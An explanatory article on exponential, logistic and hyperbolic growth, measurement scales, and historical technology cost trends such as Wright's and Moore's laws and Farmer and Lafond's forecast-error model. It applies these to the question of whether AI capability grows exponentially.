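# Exponential technological progress, disruption as dominant improvement, and whether AI progress is exponential

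## What exponential progress means

Exponential growth is growth by a constant proportion in each unit of time. Money in an account that pays 5% a year grows this way, and so do bacteria with unlimited food, as one cell becomes two, then four, then eight. Many forecasters assume that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also grow exponentially, and conclude that AI will overtake the products and workers it competes with. There is a precedent for this assumption in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But people also use "exponential" to mean just "fast", and the forecasters' conclusion follows only if growth is exponential in the strict sense.

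### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of change is proportional to its present size, dx/dt = kx. The solution of that equation is

x(t) = x₀·e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting value and k the continuous growth rate. Setting x(t) equal to 2x₀ gives e^(kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.693/k. The starting value drops out: the step from ten to twenty takes as long as the step from ten million to twenty million. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models the growth of computing power and its bearing on agreements to restrain AI, uses the relation in reverse. It assumes that total computing capacity doubles every six months and so sets k at ln 2/6, about 0.116 a month. Capacity then quadruples in a year and grows about a thousandfold in five.

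Taking the logarithm of both sides gives ln x = ln x₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. This is why charts of growth often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as tall as the gap from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line, which bends down if the growth rate falls and up if it rises.

Exponential growth is harder to recognize on an ordinary axis. A curve that runs through many doublings looks flat for most of its length and steep near the right-hand edge, and extending the chart by ten doublings moves the steep part ten doublings to the right. Over a span much shorter than one doubling, a few closely spaced readings are hardly enough to distinguish exponential from linear growth, because early exponential growth is approximately linear, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification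 using information geometry* (2021) notes.

### Slower and faster than exponential

Exponential growth has a constant proportional growth rate, (dx/dt)/x. Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, so its proportional rate falls as x grows. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) compared other growth patterns in *Doomsday*, a paper on world population. If each member of a population reproduces at a constant net rate, the population grows exponentially. If crowding lowers that rate in proportion to the population's size, growth follows the logistic curve, an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling K. They proposed that humans might be different because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. The rate would then rise with population size, producing hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date T.

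All four series in the table start at 1. The linear one adds 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The logistic one grows at almost the same rate as the exponential at first, but has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic one equals 10/(10 − t) after t years.

| | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | x₀ + at | x₀·e^(kt) | K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)) | C/(T − t)^p |
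| Proportional growth rate | a/x | k | r(1 − x/K) | p/(T − t) |
| Year 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| Year 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.67 |
| Year 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 2.5 |
| Year 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 5 |
| Year 9 | 10 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| Year 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | no value |

At year 8 the hyperbolic series is still the lowest of the four. It catches up with the straight line at year 9 and passes the exponential less than four days before year 10. Its first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. Any growth whose doubling time keeps shortening is faster than exponential, though not all such growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

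Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, with a typical error of about 7%. On this curve, population becomes infinite in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title named Friday the 13th, partly as a joke. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that hyperbolic growth consistently predicted population better than conventional demographic projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

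SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993. For the start of 2024, the formula gives about 63 billion people, while the United Nations estimate for that year, reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, is 8.2 billion. The same article says the annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, thirty years before the population fell behind. The formula implied only about 1.6% for 1963, so the population had been growing faster than forecast, and it took decades to drop below the predicted total. Anyone who watched only the totals would have noticed the change a generation late. Birchenall argues that the 1960 paper mistook the conditions of its own time for permanent ones. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected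 today's population by the year 1000.

### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

The table shows how long a logistic curve can look exponential. The two series differ by less than 2% at year 4 and by about 6% at year 6. They stay close because the logistic curve's proportional growth rate, r(1 − x/K), stays near its initial value r while x is far below the ceiling K. The rate is still 99% of r at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of r at 10%. It falls to half of r only at the inflection point, where x = K/2 and the curve stops steepening.

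Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve and doubles every 12 months when it is small. At a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened to 13.3 months, a change that measurement error can easily hide. Yet it can rise only another tenfold, which the original exponential would cover in 40 months. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects on these grounds to loose talk about AI. It cites the writer Ethan Mollick, who claimed exponential improvements everywhere and explained in an aside that he technically meant logistic ones. The post is right that this is a large concession, since logistic growth, unlike exponential growth, has a ceiling.

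Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data on an S-curve in general contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point, so even careful statistics will not reveal the ceiling. Their clearest example is a family of S-curves whose growth rate stays constant up to half the ceiling and declines only after that. Below the midpoint every curve is a pure exponential, so curves with quite different ceilings coincide exactly, and even unlimited perfect measurements from that stage could not tell them apart. They also simulated an epidemic in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two versions with very different parameters produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged strongly. New products may behave similarly, since the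 first buyers are enthusiasts and the ceiling depends on everyone else.

Forecasters who fit a logistic curve anyway tend to place the inflection point too close to the present and the ceiling too close to twice the current level, as Sandberg and colleagues show. For decades, "peak oil" forecasters likewise predicted that world production would soon peak, but it kept rising. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model to COVID-19 in Spain and similarly concluded that a slowdown in new infections during the expansion does not reveal where the maximum lies. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) holds that one can estimate the final number of infections only after the data have noticeably left the exponential curve, when the number of sick people is no longer small.

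Outside knowledge helps in estimating where a logistic curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from a logistic curve before its inflection point and estimated the ceiling, whose true value was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it, though individual estimates could be much further off. Knowing the ceiling itself helps even more. For example, an infection cannot reach more people than the population contains.

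Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law as the default when nobody understands the process behind a trend. Under this rule, a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, a seven-year-old trend has a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The rule is a useful check on people who see a bend in every new data point, but it is a weak forecast. In 1960, the population trend was nearly two thousand years old, so Lindy's law would have given it even odds of lasting two thousand more, although under the trend's own formula it could last only 66.

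### The shape depends on the unit

So far x has been a count of people or cells, and nobody disputes what it means for such a count to double. The meaning is less clear for technological performance. For example, a program that labels images might halve its error rate every year.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | −log₂(error rate) | Images per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 68% | 1.64 | 3.1 |
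| 1 | 16% | 84% | 2.64 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 3.64 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 4.64 | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 5.64 | 50 |
| 5 | 1% | 99% | 6.64 | 100 |

If a program's error rate halves every year, the number of images per error doubles and the negative logarithm of the error rate rises in a straight line. Accuracy flattens however quickly the errors disappear, because it cannot exceed 100%. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) therefore treats the negative logarithm of the error rate as a better measure than accuracy. It corrects an earlier post by the same author, which had claimed that image recognition was slowing down because the yearly gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking.

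Any series that rises steadily can be made to look linear, exponential or flattening by changing its scale. Let f(x) be the time at which the series reached the value x. Plotted against time, f(x) is a straight line, e^(f(x)) is an exponential, and 1 − e^(−f(x)) flattens towards 1. All three scales rank the systems in the same order, so if a scale captures only that order, the shape of the curve reflects the choice of scale and gives no information about the technology.

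Chess shows that the choice can be hard even with good data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of players, but that this improvement could equally be described as exponential on another scale. One such scale is the ratio of a program's expected score to that of a fixed opponent. A 400-point Elo lead makes this ratio ten to one, and a constant yearly gain in Elo multiplies it by a constant factor each year. General measures of AI have the same ambiguity. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, while time horizons measure ability by the length of task a system can complete. *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the nearly straight line of the index with the steep exponential of time horizons.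 It compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model sets the size of a point and nobody can show that the step from 115 to 130 is as large as the step from 85 to 100.

Some units avoid this problem because they mean something outside the chart. People can count dollars, transistors and hours of work, add them up and exchange them for other things. Switching from dollars to cents doesn't change the doubling time. It also matters that the unit has a real zero. The series 10, 20, 40 doubles at each step, but adding 100 to every term gives 110, 120, 140, which doesn't. Elo's zero is a convention, so it is pointless to ask how often a program's Elo doubles.

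*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines one unit of capability as one nat (a measure of information) of improvement in prediction, summed over a set of tasks. This makes exponential growth in capability mathematically well defined, but its practical meaning depends on whether the hundredth nat is as useful to people as the first.

### Inputs, performance, adoption and effect

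Even a well-chosen unit measures only one thing, and people arguing about technology regularly confuse four different measures. Inputs are the money, chips and researchers' time that developers use. Performance is what the technology can do in tests. Adoption is how many people or firms use it, and economic effect is the resulting change in output, wages or profits.

Exponential growth in inputs does not always produce exponential growth in performance. Suppose inputs C grow exponentially at rate g. If performance rises with the logarithm of inputs, P = a + b·ln C, it grows linearly, by bg per unit of time. If performance follows a power law, P = C^β, it grows exponentially at rate βg. With β = 1/2, for example, performance doubles every twelve months when inputs double every six.

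*Agreements Have a Clock* models computing capacity and capability separately. Computing capacity doubles steadily, while capability is an index that ends at 1, the point at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability grows at a rate that depends on the square root of the computing power devoted to research and on capability itself, because better models speed up the research. In the full-speed scenario, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and about 3 months to cover the second, even though computing capacity keeps growing at the same rate. These figures are derived from the model's assumptions rather than measured.

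The number of possible users limits adoption, so adoption tends to follow an S-curve however performance changes. Early on, the number of customers and revenue may both double every few months. Many successful products go through this phase, including some that hardly improve, so fast-growing sales are poor evidence of fast-growing performance.

Economic effects are a further step removed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an improved model does not automatically gain broader permissions, greater reliability or more influence in the world. Somebody has to deploy it and trust it. If a firm will let a model do a task unsupervised only at 99% reliability, steady progress from 80% to 98% may save the firm little labour, while the next percentage point may save a great deal.

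Any forecast based on exponential progress in AI therefore depends on whether the growth is exponential in a unit that has meaning outside the chart, and whether it will stay exponential long enough to matter. How long is enough depends on the gap to close. A technology that must improve tenfold to match its rival needs 3.3 doublings, which take 20 months if it doubles every six months and nearly seven years if it doubles every two years. A thousandfold improvement needs ten doublings, which take five years at the faster rate and twenty at the slower one.

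## How past technologies have improved

Engineers and economists have tested for exponential improvement in the cost and performance records of dozens of technologies, from aircraft and transistors to polyester and beer. An exponential fits most of these records fairly well, but the rates of improvement differ enormously, and few technologies have improved as fast as computing.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

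In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls as a power of the number already built:

c = c₁·n^(−w)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first aircraft, n is cumulative output and w is a constant. With w = 0.32, for example, every doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by a fifth. The first doubling takes one more aircraft, while doubling from 1,000 takes another 1,000. Time does not appear in the formula, so the unit cost stops falling if production stops.

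Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, instead tracked progress over time. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit had roughly doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for about ten years. In 1975 he forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, which cut a decade's expected growth from about a thousandfold to 32-fold.

Researchers have since extended Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, c = c₀·e^(−kt), or whose performance rises exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that if, say, solar panel manufacturers suddenly expanded faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Historical data rarely show which law is right, because production has usually grown exponentially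 too, and the two laws then predict nearly the same costs.

### What the records show

Moore had only a few years of data on one kind of device. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, covered more than a century by tracking functions instead of devices. Their earlier study covered storing, transporting and transforming information, and this one covered the same operations for energy. They measured each function by ratios of what engineers want to what they must give up for it, such as watt-hours stored per kilogram, litre or dollar. Lead-acid, nickel-cadmium and lithium-ion batteries therefore all belong to one series, which runs from 1884 to 2005.

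On a logarithmic axis, the energy storage series rose fairly steadily, with no clear sign of levelling off, although on an ordinary axis nearly all the progress appears to have come after about 1970. Progress continued as one type of battery replaced another, so a single type can follow an S-curve while energy storage as a whole keeps improving. Koh and Magee estimated that information technology improved by 19–37% a year, doubling in performance roughly every two to four years, and that energy technology improved by 3–13% a year, doubling roughly every five to twenty-three years.

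Nagy and colleagues collected yearly data on 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each record had to contain at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, for a unit that kept the same function throughout. They compared six proposed laws by hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past year and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well, falling behind mainly at long horizons. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

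Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between these laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar pattern ("experience curve" is another name for Wright's law). When Moore's law overestimates a technology's progress, Wright's law usually does too, by a similar amount.

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) studied 28 technological domains. In all of them, an exponential trend over time accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance (an r² above 0.7). When they used the number of patents in place of time, 9 of the 28 domains had an r² below 0.5. In an earlier version of the study (2014), they concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term change across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design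 in one factory.

An r² above 0.7 is weaker evidence for an exponential than it sounds, because almost any quantity that rises a great deal over the period will produce one. The logistic series in the first section's table ends at 80% of its ceiling, yet a straight line fitted to its logarithm has an r² of 0.98. Magee and colleagues say that even their best fits are not perfectly exponential, and they recommend the exponential as a foundation for more complex curves. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against linear improvement in most domains than against a gradual slowdown.

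### How far the rates differ

The table shows how quickly costs changed for some of the technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Most of that paper's data came from the same database that Nagy and colleagues used.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
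| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Electric cookers | 22 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | no fall |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | no fall |

Farmer and Lafond found 53 technologies whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount. Only five became cheaper by 30% a year or more: the first four in the table and laser diodes. The next fastest, polyester fibre, became cheaper by about 11% a year. Some important goods have not become cheaper at all. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and Farmer and Lafond report that more than a hundred minerals have similarly flat price histories.

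A sample of 53 is small. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover nearly everything people patent. They sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. Most of these domains have no performance records, so they estimated improvement rates indirectly, from how central a domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents.

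Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. Integrated chips, the best-known example of exponential progress, improve by an estimated 36.5% a year, which means a doubling about every two years. Only 201 of the 1,757 technology domains, about 11%, improve faster than chips.

These estimates depend on a much smaller set of measurements. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides the performance records behind the method, which cover only 30 domains. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) built an earlier measure from the importance of a domain's patents and how soon later patents cite them. Its correlation with measured rates was 0.76, which leaves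 about 42% of the variation unexplained. Patent-based estimates can probably distinguish the improvement rate of hair removal from that of software, but a difference between 30% and 40% a year may not mean much.

Technological domains improve at very different rates. Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, go further and assert that a domain improving much faster than its competitors will almost always come to dominate their markets. This claim needs evidence beyond the differences in rates.

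### How wrong an extrapolation can be

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the forecast errors from extrapolating an exponential trend should be, then checked their estimates against historical data.

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through y and treat each year's deviation as temporary noise. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that

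y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, y changes by an average amount μ (the drift, which is negative if costs are falling) plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. A shock has a permanent effect, unlike noise around a fixed line. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also goes up by 20%.

To forecast τ years ahead from a record of m yearly changes, they start from the latest value and extend the average change:

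ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ, where μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)]/m

The individual changes between the first and last points cancel out, so only those two points affect the estimated drift.

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate during the τ years and contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

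variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five yearly changes on record, the bracket equals 10 at a five-year horizon and 100 at a twenty-year horizon. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure drops to about 32. A short record therefore hurts forecasts most at long horizons, where most of the error comes from misjudging the slope. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same record, which doubles the average squared error relative to the estimated K² when the record has only five changes.

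Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on their 53 improving technologies. From each possible past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the six years of data up to that point (five yearly changes), which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K for that technology so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as transistors and milk. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they ran the same procedure on thousands of simulated records to account for this.

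The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the simple random walk ignores this. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

The variance of the forecast error becomes K²·A*/(1 + θ²), where

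A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. A θ of 0.63 for all the technologies matched the observed errors well at nearly every horizon.

They chose that value to fit these errors, so the match in overall size is unsurprising. More impressively, the same value worked across so many forecast horizons, and errors shrank about as much as predicted when they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although fewer technologies have records long enough to test this.

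Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. On the line Farmer and Lafond fitted, the size of a typical shock, K, is about 0.06 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year. The faster technology is harder to forecast in absolute terms, but its direction is clearer because a typical shock is smaller than a year's progress, whereas for the slower technology it is slightly larger.

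### A forecast for solar modules

Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the logarithm of the price changed by an average of −0.10 a year (the drift), with a standard deviation of 0.15 (K). They used these estimates to forecast prices up to 2030.

For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, so the central forecast for the change in y is −0.10 × 17 = −1.7, which gives a price of 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The simple bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8, and the carry-over of shocks raises it to 47.4. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.03. About 95% of the distribution lies within two standard deviations, which is within a factor of 7.9 of the central price. The same calculation for two earlier years gives the other rows of the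 table.

| Year | Central forecast, $ per watt | 95% band | Chance of a price above the 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19–1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07–1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.18 | 5% |

The band for 2030 is too wide to be much help to an investor planning a factory. Part of the width comes from the early 2000s, when prices moved far from the trend and raised the estimate of K. The forecast still gives a high probability that modules will be cheaper than in 2013, and the probability is higher for 2030 than for 2018 because the expected price decline grows faster than the uncertainty. The forecast covers only the module, while the full cost of solar electricity also includes installation and, as solar power expands, storage.

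Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast the cost of household solar electricity. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Extrapolations of this kind can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Experts have made larger errors on the optimistic side, underestimating the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

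### Selection, units and broken trends

These studies could only use technologies that somebody had kept records of, and people probably keep better records of products that succeed. Nagy and colleagues included all the data they could find and argued that a large sample would make any biases random. That argument is reasonable for measurement errors, but the sample still omits technologies that failed before anyone collected ten years of prices.

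The samples also draw heavily on one industry. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the sample and found the same pattern of error growth, which shows that a handful of unusual technologies did not produce the result. But a bias that affects the whole sample would also be present in each half, so this check could not detect it.

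Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar, because they wanted to study improving technologies. But they judged improvement from each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster would not yet have seen. Their error bands therefore suit technologies that keep improving, and are too narrow for a new technology that might not. The patent-based estimates assign rates to 1,757 domains without this kind of selection, but they still depend on the 30 domains with measured performance.

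Researchers also choose their measures of performance in hindsight, so they could pick whichever gives the neatest trend line. Koh and Magee reduced this risk by starting from broad functions and using several measures for most of them. In energy storage, batteries improved on all three measures, but the best type of battery depended on the measure. Lithium batteries stored the most energy per unit of weight and volume, while no other type had overtaken lead-acid batteries on energy stored per dollar.

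Cost per unit, the measure in the two large forecasting studies, has a different weakness, which is that the unit changes over time. A modern television does far more than an old one, so its price understates the improvement. Power stations have become cleaner and safer, so the cost of their electricity understates their improvement too. Farmer and Lafond argue that better units would very likely make the forecasts more accurate, and that their results are therefore a lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be. It is plausible that better units would reduce the noise, but nobody has collected the data to check the argument across so many technologies.

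Some of the trends also broke. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks explicitly, but the errors they measured include those the breaks caused. Their bands therefore allow for breaks like those in the sample, but not for a kind that none of the 53 technologies had yet experienced. They conclude that breaks are not so large or so common as to make forecasting impossible. Breaks can speed up improvement as well as slow it. Over long periods, information technology has improved faster than exponentially, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

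### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

Moore's law for transistor counts has now lasted longer than that. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2019 test in which researchers fitted it to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the following four years. All the actual counts fell within the prediction intervals.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives about 310 billion in 2025 and 440 billion in 2026. Nvidia reports 208 billion transistors for its 2025 Blackwell Ultra processor and 336 billion for its 2026 Rubin processor. By this rough comparison, the largest mainstream processors are only about a year behind that pace after more than fifty years.

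They stay that close partly because they use more silicon. Each of these processors joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon), both about as large as a lithography machine can print. A single die has half as many transistors and is about three years behind. Extra silicon costs money, so doubling the count no longer means that each transistor costs half as much. The price of a transistor fell by 39% a year over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, but transistor counts alone are not enough to tell whether prices are still falling nearly that fast.

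## Why improvement compounds and why it slows

Several mechanisms can produce exponential improvement, and each breaks down under different conditions. Most require something else to grow exponentially first, such as output, the stock of ideas or the number of researchers.

### From growing output to falling cost

The usual reasoning behind Wright's law, given in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), is that a firm gains experience as it makes more units, so it finds more improvements and produces more cheaply. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed how the law can lead to an exponential fall in cost over time.

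Start with the law's formula, c = c₁·n^(−w), and suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially, n = n₀·e^(rt). Substituting the second equation into the first gives

c(t) = c₁·(n₀·e^(rt))^(−w) = c₀·e^(−wrt)

where c₀ = c₁·n₀^(−w) is the cost at the start. This is Moore's law in its general form, with a rate of decline k = wr.

For example, suppose a product costs $100 after the first 1,000 units, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a fifth (w = 0.32), and cumulative output doubles every two years. Then r is 0.35 and k is 0.11, so the cost falls by about 11% a year and halves every 6.2 years. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the market is saturated by year 10 and yearly sales stop growing.

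| Year | Cumulative output, sales keep growing | Cost | Cumulative output, sales constant after year 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 10 | 32,000 | $33 | 32,000 | $33 |
| 20 | 1,024,000 | $11 | 126,000 | $21 |
| 30 | 32,768,000 | $3.50 | 219,000 | $18 |

With constant sales, the cost falls by 36% in the second decade and 16% in the third. Wright's law still holds, and the engineers learn as much from each doubling of cumulative production as before, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

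Nagy and colleagues checked Sahal's argument on their 62 technologies. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. For each technology, they calculated w from Sahal's formula, w = k/r, and compared it with the w they got by fitting Wright's law directly. The two values agreed closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* adds that the match is so good because cumulative output fluctuates less than yearly output, so it stays close to an exponential even if sales are erratic.

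Rockets are a recent example of Wright's law. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs since the start of the space age, found that a 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space was associated with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. The relationship has been tighter since 2000, with an r² of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the whole period.

Such a correlation does not show that output causes the savings. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) discusses work by the economist William Nordhaus, who assumes that causation runs both ways, because a cheaper product also sells better. Suppose yearly sales are proportional to c^(−ε), where ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Cumulative output then grows at a rate proportional to n^(wε). It grows exponentially if wε equals 1, more slowly if wε is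 smaller, and hyperbolically if wε is larger. With w = 0.32, exponential growth requires an ε of about 3. Few products sell 3% more for each 1% off the price, so exponential growth usually also requires buyers with rising incomes or new uses for the product.

### Why cost follows a power law

Sahal assumed Wright's law, whereas *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derived it from random trial and error.

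In their simplest case, a product has a single component, which costs between 0 and 1. At each attempt, an engineer draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps the new version if it is cheaper. If the cost is c, the chance of success is also c, and a success halves the cost on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore about −c × c/2, or −c²/2. One attempt in ten succeeds when the cost is 0.1, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Each success still halves the cost on average, but takes longer to find. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is a power law once t is large.

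Real components affect each other. A lighter engine may need a different mount, for instance. McNerney and colleagues therefore let each component affect d components, including itself. An attempt now changes the costs of all d, and the engineer keeps the changes only if their total falls. Improving several costs at once is harder, and after many attempts

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd = 1, the engineers must double the number of attempts to halve the cost. If γd = 3, they need eight times as many, and each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for real products. The number of components does not affect the exponent, though a product with more of them takes longer to settle into the power law.

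In most designs, some components have more connections than others. A component can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. It improves fastest through whichever of these components has the fewest connections. The component that improves slowest, even by its fastest route, eventually accounts for most of the cost. In one simulated design with a single bottleneck of this kind, the total cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. In another, four components were equally slow and the cost fell steadily.

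Here t is the number of attempts. The model reproduces Wright's law if attempts grow in proportion to production, but cost falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If γd = 3 and the number of attempts per year is fixed, a cost that took until year 10 to halve would halve again in about year 80.

### Inventions that combine earlier ones

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) propose that attempts might grow exponentially because inventors build new ideas from old ones. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed ideas from bicycles, birds' wings and windmills to work out how to control an aeroplane.

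In their model, each idea gets one chance per time step to combine with another, so N ideas form N/2 pairs. Each pair produces a new idea with probability P:

N(t+1) = N(t)·(1 + P/2)

The number of ideas grows exponentially at the rate K = ln(1 + P/2). With P = 0.25, K is 0.118 and the number doubles about every six steps.

This version has no limit because inventors can combine the same two ideas over and over. Basnet and Magee considered that unrealistic, so they allowed each new idea to use a basic idea only once. A basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to use, such as trapping light inside a glass fibre to carry it along the fibre. Inventors can then make at most 2^n − 1 combinations from n basic ideas, which is 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each additional basic idea roughly doubles this limit. The number of ideas now follows an S-curve and levels off when inventors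 have tried every combination.

New basic ideas come from science, which depends on instruments that inventors build. In the simulations, a new basic idea appeared each time scientific understanding grew by a factor of R.

| Basic ideas at the start | R | Average growth rate of ideas | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.123 | smooth |
| 5 | 5 | 0.039 | repeated long stalls |
| 10 | 5 | 0.117 | smooth for a long time, then stalls |
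| 20 | 5 | 0.119 | smooth |

The simulation that started with ten basic ideas and R = 5 eventually stalled, but until then it grew just like the simulations that never stalled. As with other S-curves, its early growth did not show that there was a ceiling.

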